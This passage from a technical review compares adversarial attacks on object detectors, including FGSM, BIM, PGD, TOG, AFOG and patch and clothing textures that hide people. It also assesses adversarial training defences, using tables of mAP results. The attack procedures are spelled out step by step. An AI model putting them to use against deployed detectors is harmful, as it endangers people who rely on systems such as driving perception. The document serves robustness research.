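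BIM and PGD performed almost equally well. The paper describes its own attack as 18.2 percent more effective than BIM and 17.4 percent more effective than PGD. If these percentages refer to the remaining AP, the two baselines' scores differed by about 1 percent of their value, or less than half a point of AP. A second comparison, without the 8/255 limit, supports that reading. BIM left an AP of 23.1 percent and PGD left 21.6 percent, and the paper gives the new attack an advantage of 17.7 and 12.0 percent, respectively. Subtracting those percentages from the remaining AP gives the new attack a score of 19.0 in both cases.

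The other study seems to find a difference. In *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning*, Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) attacked DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone on 100 driving images, using IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. They started from the toolbox's default epsilon of 0.3, which produced obvious noise, and lowered it to 0.1 by hand.

| Attack | Epsilon | Step size | Steps | Success rate | Mean perturbation |
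|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 99% | 0.092 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 100% | 0.064 |
| BIM | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 100% | 0.058 |

Ahmed and colleagues describe the mean perturbation as the average change needed to cause an error, and they conclude that BIM is slightly stealthier than the others. But none of the three attacks searched for the smallest change. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full epsilon, so its mean had to be close to 0.1, falling short only because some values reached black or white. The toolbox has an option to make FGSM search for the smallest successful epsilon, but it was switched off.

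The gap between PGD and BIM comes from the step size. PGD had no random start in this test, so the two attacks were the same algorithm with steps of 0.1 and 0.05. The 0.1 step equals the budget, so the total change to a pixel value can only be −0.1, 0 or 0.1, ignoring the limits at black and white. The 0.05 step also allows changes of −0.05 and 0.05.

Suppose the gradient's sign is as likely to be positive as negative at each step. Over 100 steps, a value then spends equal time at every level it can reach, and the mean size of the change is

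$$\text{PGD: } \frac{0.1+0+0.1}{3} \approx 0.067, \qquad \text{BIM: } \frac{0.1+0.05+0+0.05+0.1}{5} = 0.060$$

The reported means are 0.064 and 0.058, just below these figures, so a difference in step size is enough to explain BIM's apparent stealth. Under the same assumption, an even smaller step with enough iterations would bring the mean down towards 0.05.

The success rates are all close to 100 percent, so they are a poor measure of the attacks' relative strength. An epsilon of 0.1 is 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about three times the usual 8. Ahmed and colleagues also do not define success precisely or report mAP. In their examples, the detector missed some objects and labelled a car as a cat, so an image may have counted as a success even if the detector still identified much of the scene correctly.

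#### Steps that follow the size of the gradient

The new attack in *GLH* multiplies the gradient by a small constant, whereas BIM and PGD use only the gradient's sign. Pixels with large gradients, which tend to lie on objects, therefore change more than the background. The attack also sets the smallest and the most extreme gradient values to zero. After the first step, it adds a gradient computed on a version of the image that keeps mainly edges and fine detail.

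At ten steps, this attack did more damage than either baseline, with higher SSIM and PSNR. The higher PSNR suggests that steps scaled by the gradient do more damage for a given L2 length than sign steps do. Ozbulak and colleagues found much the same on classifiers. The comparison doesn't apply under an L-infinity budget, because the new attack had no such limit and probably changed some pixels by far more than 8/255.

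The paper also varied the weights on the class, objectness and box-position losses. Raising any of them made the attack more damaging, but raising the class weight distorted the image most, so the researchers concluded that objectness and box position were better targets. This conclusion is hard to judge because, in their attack, a larger weight produces a larger gradient and therefore a larger step. With sign steps, only the balance between the weights would matter. A test at equal perturbation size would separate the effect of the loss from that of the step size.

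### The best loss can change with the number of steps

Nguyen and colleagues tested TOG in a way that comes close to comparing one FGSM step with ten BIM steps, although they did not run the five attacks under those names. The table gives the mAP that remained after the attacks.

| TOG version | Faster R-CNN, one step | Faster R-CNN, ten steps | YOLOv3, one step | YOLOv3, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
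| Untargeted | 48.30 | 25.80 | 45.00 | 21.70 |
| Vanishing | 44.80 | 40.20 | 39.90 | 32.10 |
| Fabrication | 51.40 | 45.00 | 45.60 | 38.30 |

The vanishing attack did the most damage to both detectors with one step, but the untargeted attack was well ahead with ten, so the best choice of loss depends on the number of steps. On Faster R-CNN, the nine extra steps lowered mAP by a further 22.5 points for the untargeted attack and by only 4.6 for the vanishing attack.

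Conflicts between goals may explain the reversal. With a single step, there are no later steps to correct errors, so the attack benefits from a loss with one simple aim. Similarly, Choi and Tian found that FGSM did better with the objectness loss alone than with the full loss, while PGD did nearly equally well with either. Over ten steps, the untargeted attack can create false boxes and wrong labels as well as hide objects. But the vanishing attack doesn't always stall this early. In the original tests by Chow and colleagues, ten steps of it reduced YOLOv3's mAP on Pascal VOC to 0.32.

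The one-step attacks may also have been weaker than a true FGSM. Nguyen and colleagues report a PSNR of about 32.8 decibels for these attacks on Faster R-CNN, equivalent to a root mean square change of about 6/255. Changing every pixel value by the full 10/255 would give 28.1 decibels. Clipping values at black or white explains some of the difference, but most of it more likely comes from a step size smaller than epsilon. If so, the table overstates how much of the gain came from repeating the step.

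The limit of ten queries affected other attacks unequally. DPatch, which places a visible patch in the image, normally runs for 1,000 to 20,000 iterations. With ten, it lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 6.37 percent. This is fair evidence of what an attacker can do with DPatch in ten queries, but not of how strong DPatch is when run to completion.

#### Earlier evaluations

Nguyen and colleagues also summarise two earlier evaluations. In one of them, Xu and colleagues tested six attacks designed for detectors and recorded mAP, iterations, time and distortion. UEA and one patch attack took at most 0.05 seconds per image, while DAG, RAP, Daedalus and the other patch attack took from one minute to more than ten. Daedalus made over 600 queries, several times as many as DAG and RAP.

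Xu and colleagues ran three of the six attacks on one-stage detectors and the other three on a two-stage detector, so a difference in time between attacks from different groups could come from the detector rather than the attack. Comparisons within a group, such as DAG with UEA in the two-stage group, are more reliable.

Du and colleagues tested 13 attacks, 11 of them from image classification, on 6 one-stage and 12 two-stage detectors. They measured mAP on Pascal VOC and COCO, both with and without access to the detector's weights. Their design is closer than most to the one needed to compare the five attacks, but they did not release their code, so it is hard for others to check the losses and step sizes behind the scores.

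### Perturbations made on another network

*Evaluation of the Robustness of Object Detection Models Against Adversarial Attacks* lists FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD as attacks on YOLOv5, but the perturbations came from ResNet18, an image classifier. The paper reports that a small amount of noise can mislead the detector, which is evidence that some of the effect transfers from ResNet18 to YOLOv5. An evaluator cannot use these results to rank the attacks against YOLOv5, because the attack that works best on ResNet18 may not transfer best.

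Nguyen and colleagues ran their transfer test on 500 COCO images with EBAD, an attack designed to change labels and to transfer between detectors. They generated perturbations on each of seven detectors and tested them on that detector and the other six. The table gives the percentage drop in mAP.

| Detector under attack | Perturbations from its own gradients | Average for perturbations from the other six |
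|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.44 | 9.96 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 22.83 | 5.10 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.38 | 4.41 |
| RetinaNet | 27.40 | 11.10 |
| FCOS | 18.27 | 6.62 |
| DETR | 8.01 | 7.85 |
| GLIP | 14.85 | 4.58 |

The detectors rank differently in the two columns. YOLOv3 with MobileNet was the weakest of the seven against attacks computed from its own gradients, but the strongest against attacks computed from the other detectors' gradients. A transfer test therefore cannot replace a white-box test, even just for ranking detectors.

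DETR's small white-box drop probably reflects a poor attack more than a robust detector. Nguyen and colleagues count DETR among the relatively robust detectors because its white-box drop was the smallest. But perturbations made on RetinaNet and on YOLOv3 with MobileNet lowered its mAP by 8.81 and 8.17 percent, both more than perturbations made with DETR's own gradients. An attacker who can read DETR's weights should do more damage than one who relies on another model's gradients.

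Transfer figures also depend heavily on perturbation size. The strongest setting in *GLH*, 39 steps on YOLOR, lowered YOLOv5's AP from 37.40 to 15.30, a drop of 59 percent. YOLOv6's AP fell by 57 percent and YOLOv7's by 68 percent. These drops are several times larger than the averages in the table. *GLH* set no L-infinity limit on its perturbations and accepted an SSIM as low as 0.7, whereas TOG's perturbations at 8/255 had an SSIM of about 0.87. YOLOR also resembles the other YOLO detectors more closely than, say, Faster R-CNN resembles DETR.

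### The studies side by side

The next table adds the comparisons by Chow, Choi and Cilloni and their colleagues to those above. All budgets are L-infinity budgets.

| Study | Detectors and images | Attacks | Budget | Steps | Measure | What the design can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | YOLOv5, one traffic-sign image per attack | All five | Not given | Not given | Label and confidence | Each attack can succeed at least once |
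| DetecBench | 61 detectors, COCO | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 8/255 | 1 and up to 20 | mAP | A rough ranking of detectors under one generic attack |
| Ahmed and colleagues | DETR, 100 driving images | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 25.5/255 | 1 and 100 | Success rate, mean perturbation | All three succeed when the budget is large |
| *GLH* | YOLOR, COCO | BIM, PGD and a new attack | 8/255 for BIM and PGD | 10 | AP, recall, SSIM, PSNR | BIM and PGD do nearly equal damage |
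| Nguyen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, COCO | TOG, EBAD and others | 10/255, except for patches | 1 and 10 | mAP, time, PSNR | The best loss depends on the number of steps |
| Chow and colleagues | YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN, mainly VOC | TOG, DAG, RAP, UEA | 8/255 for TOG | 10 for TOG | mAP, time, distortion | Ten sign steps can nearly eliminate mAP |
| Choi and Tian | YOLOv4, road scenes | FGSM, PGD | 2/255 to 8/255 | 1 and 10 | mAP | Objectness is the most damaging loss term on this detector |
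| Cilloni and colleagues | SSD300 and Faster R-CNN, VOC | FGSM, PGD, focused attack | PGD used less of it than FGSM | 1 and 5 | mAP, time | A loss on confident boxes helps at equal step settings |

The studies report different gains from using BIM or PGD instead of FGSM. In Choi and Tian's test at 8/255, ten steps doubled the damage from attacking the objectness loss but added nothing to the damage from attacking the class loss. In Cilloni and colleagues' test on SSD300, PGD with short steps lowered mAP only 3.3 points more than FGSM did. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, untargeted TOG did more than three times as much damage to Faster R-CNN with ten steps as with one. Ahmed and colleagues found almost no difference, but at their budget FGSM had already succeeded on 99 images out of 100.

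Differences in loss, step size and budget account for most of this spread. Repeating a step helps little if the loss hardly affects the score, or if the budget is so large that a single step can do as much damage as several. The results are consistent with a large advantage for BIM and PGD at small budgets, if the loss is effective and the steps are long enough.

It is harder to explain why studies disagree about how much damage ten sign steps can do at 8/255. Chow and colleagues' TOG attack reduced YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 54.16 to 3.52. *GLH* describes the effect of BIM and PGD on YOLOR as not significant, although both studies used the same budget and number of steps and followed the gradient of all three terms of the training loss. *GLH* attributes the weak effect to sign steps ignoring the size of the gradient, but that can't be the whole reason, because TOG uses sign steps too.

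The detector still had an AP of 23.1 percent under BIM after the researchers lifted the budget, so the budget was not the main obstacle either. Ten short steps would limit the attack even without a budget, and resizing may also have weakened it. *GLH* notes that YOLOR interpolates images of irregular size, which weakens a perturbation, and its own attack pads each image to 640 by 640 pixels to avoid this. If BIM and PGD ran without the padding, resizing would have weakened their perturbations before the images reached the detector. The two detectors also differ, and YOLOR may be harder to attack. Running TOG's code on YOLOR would help separate these explanations.

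Published results conflict most for DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone. Ahmed and colleagues found that it failed on all 100 images under BIM and PGD, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it lost only 8 percent of its mAP. Ahmed and colleagues allowed two and a half times the perturbation and used 100 steps. Nguyen and colleagues used at most ten queries and an attack that worked no better with DETR's own gradients than with another detector's. Ahmed and colleagues may also have counted a single wrong label as a success, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured mAP over every object in 500 images. Neither result gives a usable estimate of DETR's robustness at 8/255.

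## Transformer detectors and adversarially trained detectors

Most published comparisons test attacks on undefended convolutional detectors, where several methods bring mAP close to zero. Transformer detectors compute their training loss differently, which changes the gradient an attack follows. Adversarially trained detectors keep part of their mAP under attack, so differences between attacks are easier to see.

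### How matching changes the gradient

SSD assigns each real object to reference boxes at fixed positions, so the assignment stays the same however the attacker changes the image. DETR's 100 predictions have no fixed positions or order, so the training program has to decide which prediction to compare with which object. Carion and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest one-to-one pairing. The cost of pairing object $i$ with prediction $k$ is

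$$C(i,k) = -\hat{p}_k(c_i) + \ell_{\text{box}}(b_i, \hat{b}_k)$$

where $c_i$ and $b_i$ are the object's class and box. The cost is low when the prediction gives the right class a high probability and places the box well. An image with 7 objects allows about 80 trillion pairings, but the algorithm finds the cheapest without trying them all. The loss is then

$$L = \sum_{i} \left[-\log \hat{p}_{\sigma(i)}(c_i) + \ell_{\text{box}}(b_i, \hat{b}_{\sigma(i)})\right] - \lambda \sum_{k\ \text{unpaired}} \log \hat{p}_k(\varnothing)$$

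Here $\sigma(i)$ is the prediction chosen for object $i$, $\varnothing$ means "no object", and $\lambda$ is a weight.

The pairing contributes no gradient. Each PGD step follows the gradient for the current pairing, and the pairing may change at the next step. Suppose an image contains one dog, and predictions A and B both have well-placed boxes. The only labels are "dog" and "no object". A gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3, so the algorithm pairs the dog with A. With $\lambda$ set to 1 for simplicity, the loss is $-\log 0.9 - \log 0.7$, or 0.46.

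An attack on this loss lowers A's dog probability. When that probability reaches 0.25, the matching pairs the dog with B instead of A. The loss is then 1.49, whereas the old pairing would have given 1.74. A's target is now "no object", so its gradient reverses. The attack now raises the loss by making A detect something, which may bring the dog back. FGSM avoids this problem because it takes only one step.

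An attacker could keep the clean image's pairing, but then the loss would no longer measure damage. If A falls to 0.05 and B rises to 0.95, the loss under the old pairing is 6.0, even though the detector still reports the dog correctly. A loss that needs no pairing avoids both problems. TOG's vanishing loss needs none because its list of objects is empty, so the target for every prediction is "no object". The focused loss of Cilloni and colleagues also needs no pairing.

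In practice, changes in the pairing do not protect a detector from PGD. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* tested DN-DETR, a later version of DETR, with 20 PGD steps on the class loss at an epsilon of 4/255. On COCO, its AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 61.9 to 0.2 percent, almost as low as Faster R-CNN's 0.1. When PGD used the box loss instead, AP was 6.4 percent for DN-DETR and 0.1 for Faster R-CNN. The experiment does not show whether matching caused that gap.

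### AFOG: PGD with a weight for each pixel

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues designed an attack called AFOG to work on both transformer and convolutional detectors. They describe it in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025). AFOG multiplies a perturbation $P$ by an "attention map" $A$, which holds a weight for each pixel:

$$x'_t = \Pi\left[x + A_t \odot P_t\right]$$

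The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication value by value. The attack runs as follows:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and treat its detections as the correct answers.
2. Set every weight in $A$ to 1 and fill $P$ with random values between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
3. Compute the sum of the class and box losses on the attacked image.
4. Update $P$ with the sign of its gradient and $A$ with a normalised gradient.
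5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times.

If the weights stayed at 1, this would be PGD with a random start. Leaving the projection aside, the gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_i} = P_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}$$

A weight therefore grows where the perturbation already pushes the pixel in a damaging direction, and shrinks where it pushes the wrong way. The map works much like a separate step size for each pixel. (The paper's formulas add the two gradients while its pseudocode subtracts them, so anyone implementing AFOG should check that the damage grows.)

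Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG on 12 transformer detectors with an epsilon of 0.031. They also tried a vanishing version that uses an empty list of objects, and a fabrication version that treats even the detector's low-confidence predictions as certain. The table gives mAP on COCO for seven of the detectors and the time per image for the standard attack on an A100 card.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication | Seconds |
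|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 1.45 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 1.63 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.41 |
| ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 6.88 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 7.13 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 54.34 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 13.20 |

DETR lost 90 percent of its mAP in ten steps at 8/255, so the 8 percent drop under EBAD came from a weak attack.

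Most of AFOG's damage comes from its PGD component. The attention map improved the result by 15.1 percent on average and by at most 30.6 percent, on the InternImage detector. AFOG reduced InternImage's mAP from 56.9 to 7.3, so the version without the map must have reduced it to about 10, which means ordinary sign steps did more than 90 percent of the damage to that detector.

The vanishing version of AFOG, which uses a different loss, was stronger than the standard version on 11 of the 12 detectors, and by more than 16 points on AlignDETR and DETA. Unstable pairing under Hungarian matching could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it, because DETA assigns pairs by IoU instead.

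Yahn and colleagues also compare AFOG with eleven earlier attacks on DETR and Swin, and report an 82.7 percent improvement over the next strongest attack on Swin. They copied the rival scores from other papers, where the attacks used different perturbation budgets and numbers of steps. Seven of the eleven attacks, including the runner-up, used perturbations made on another network, which a white-box attack should easily beat. Their comparison table also omits plain PGD.

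AFOG and TOG performed similarly on older detectors. AFOG reduced mAP to 2.28 on YOLOv3, 0.50 on SSD300 and 2.38 on Faster R-CNN, each within about 2 points of TOG's score. (The paper's text gives 2.62 for YOLOv3 and 2.07 for Faster R-CNN.) Both attacks eliminated nearly all of the detectors' mAP, so the remaining gaps are little evidence of which attack is stronger.

### Training detectors on attacked images

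Adversarial training replaces the clean training images with attacked ones. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that give a low loss even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\ y;\ \theta)\right]$$

Training cannot solve the inner problem exactly, so it uses a quick attack. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* used a form of FGSM with a random start:

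1. Add random noise within the budget to each training image.
2. Take one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the class-loss gradient, and project the result back into the budget.
3. From the same noisy image, make a second version using the box loss.
4. Keep whichever version gives the higher total loss, and update the weights on it.

The paper calls this method MTD and compares it with training on the class loss alone, the box loss alone, and the full loss. All the tests used SSD, Pascal VOC images, and an epsilon of 8/255. The next table gives mAP under PGD on the class and box losses, and under the detector attacks DAG and RAP.

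| Training | Clean | PGD, class | PGD, box | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Class loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Full loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| MTD (class or box loss) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Adversarial training changed the ranking of the attacks. PGD on the box loss was the strongest attack on the standard detector, but attacking the class loss did more damage to every adversarially trained detector. DAG was the strongest attack on the detector trained with the box loss, reducing its score to 17.2, compared with 26.5 under the box-loss attack.

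The detector trained on the box loss resisted class-loss attacks slightly better than the one trained on the class loss, and the reverse was true for box-loss attacks. The paper does not explain this result.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* reports a drop of nearly 30 points, from 77.5 for a standard SSD to 48.0 for MTD. The standard SSD in MTD's own paper scored 72.1, which makes the drop 24 points.

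To find out why clean accuracy falls, the researchers briefly trained the MTD model on either clean or attacked images and measured the change in loss on the other kind. For most images, training on one kind raised the loss on the other. Their detector, RobustDet, therefore has several sets of convolution filters. A small network estimates whether an image is clean or attacked and mixes the filters accordingly.

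### Separating the attacks

*On the Importance of Backbone* retested these defences with a smaller PGD step of a quarter of epsilon. It trained its own versions of MTD and of the class-balanced method from *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, but used RobustDet's released weights. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on Pascal VOC, again at 8/255. "Balanced" means the sum of the class and box losses, weighted for unequal numbers of objects per class.

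| Detector | Training | Clean | Class | Box | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Standard | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| SSD | MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| SSD | Class-balanced | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| SSD | Full loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| SSD | RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Full loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
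| Faster R-CNN | Full loss, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |

All three attacks reduced the standard Faster R-CNN's AP to 0.2 or less. After adversarial training on the full loss, the detector kept an AP of 19.0 under the class attack and 40.3 under the box attack. This difference didn't show on the undefended detector because both attacks had reduced its AP to almost zero. The class attack was also stronger than the box attack on LipSSD, the defended detector that Lébé and colleagues tested.

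In this test, MTD did no better than ordinary training on the full loss, contrary to the results in its original paper. Its AP under the class attack was 19.6, compared with 29.1 in that paper, even though the new version was more accurate on clean images. The smaller attack step probably explains part of this drop.

The original paper found that the scores of its adversarially trained detectors hardly changed as PGD took more steps. This is weak evidence that FGSM and PGD perform alike on such detectors because, according to *On the Importance of Backbone*, the earlier evaluations used steps as large as epsilon. These experiments also can't be used to rank L-BFGS or Carlini-Wagner, since they used PGD, DAG and RAP.

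RobustDet kept almost all its clean accuracy but failed under these small steps, probably because it processed the attacked images with filters suited to clean ones.

### Robust backbones and cheaper training

The last row of the table comes from a new training recipe in *On the Importance of Backbone*, which started from a backbone already trained on attacked ImageNet photographs, then trained the whole detector on attacked images with a lower learning rate for the backbone. Earlier methods started from a backbone trained on clean ImageNet photographs and introduced attacks only when training the detector. The new recipe raised Faster R-CNN's AP by 11 points on clean images and by 13 under the class attack.

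FreeAT generated the training images. It updates the weights and the pixels together, since one backward pass gives the gradients for both. It uses each batch four times in a row, carrying the perturbation over each time, and makes fewer passes through the data set to keep the total computation close to that of ordinary training. Generating the images with ten PGD steps instead took about ten times as long and produced a detector that performed nearly the same, with an AP of 68.9 on clean images and 32.4 under the class attack.

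With this recipe, transformer and convolutional detectors were about equally robust. Under the class attack at an epsilon of 4/255 on COCO, DN-DETR scored 27.7, Faster R-CNN 25.5, and FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors, 25.2. Replacing their ResNet-50 backbone with a robust ConvNeXt-T added 4 to 7 points, more than the gap between any two of the detectors. DetecBench had found only marginal differences between backbone types, but its main results were for detectors without this kind of training.

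The choice of loss still mattered. The adversarially trained FCOS scored 46.6 on clean images and 44.4 under the box attack, so testing with the box loss alone would have missed nearly all of its weakness.

### From small perturbations to patches and clothing

A detector trained against small changes across the whole image may fail against a visible pattern. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors against both. Their method places a patch at a random position inside about half of the object boxes, divides it into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It then adds noise of up to 4/255 to the whole image.

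One of their tests was masked PGD, which applies the usual sign steps only inside a patch on each object:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left[\delta_t + \alpha\, M \odot \text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x + M \odot \delta_t,\ y)\right]$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the patches and 0 elsewhere. The attack took 200 steps of size 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, enough for a pixel to cross the whole colour range. Each patch covered 1 to 5 percent of its object's box.

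Li and colleagues also ran three attacks designed to hide people from detectors: a printable patch, a repeating clothing texture and a camouflage texture. These tests used images of people, while masked PGD used all the COCO classes, so scores are comparable only within a column. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. "Small noise" means the recipe with a robust backbone.

| Detector | Training | Masked PGD | Printable patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
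|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-DETR | Standard | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Small noise | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |
| FCOS | Standard | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Small noise | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |

Masked PGD hardly separated the two kinds of adversarial training, with gaps of 0.7 points on DN-DETR and 1.1 on FCOS. The printable patch separated them by 33 and 28 points. The DN-DETR trained on small noise resisted masked PGD well but had no useful accuracy left against either texture. On FCOS, small-noise training even made the printable patch more effective. On Faster R-CNN, PBCAT's lead under masked PGD was larger, at 37.8 to 30.7. (The text of the paper gives the lead as 6.1 points, but these scores differ by 7.1.)

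### Generic or detector-specific attacks

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* argues that a benchmark needs attacks that run on every architecture without adaptation. If researchers had to rewrite DAG for each of 61 detectors, a detector's high score might only mean that its version of DAG was poor. Some specialised attacks also suit only a few architectures. AttentionFool, for example, targets the attention calculation in transformers. Yahn and colleagues report that it gave inconsistent results on two versions of DETR and cannot run on YOLO.

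The benchmark's researchers acknowledge that BIM and PGD may miss weaknesses specific to detection, and they plan to add attacks designed for detectors. Such attacks can change the ranking of adversarially trained SSDs. Under PGD on the class loss, the SSD trained on the box loss scored higher than the one trained on the class loss, 23.7 to 21.8. Under DAG, it scored far lower, 17.2 to 28.0. The type of AFOG attack also affected the gap between AlignDETR and ViTDet. AlignDETR scored 14 points higher under standard AFOG, but the two were less than a point apart under the vanishing version.

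However, a specialised attack is not always stronger. RAP did the least damage to every SSD in the same test, probably because it targets region proposal networks, which SSD does not have.

Generic attacks such as PGD also don't guarantee an equally hard test for every detector, even with the same epsilon and number of steps, because the step rule is fixed but the loss depends on the detector's design. Evaluators can keep the step rule fixed for comparability, try several losses on each detector, add a specialised attack where one exists, and report each detector's lowest score.
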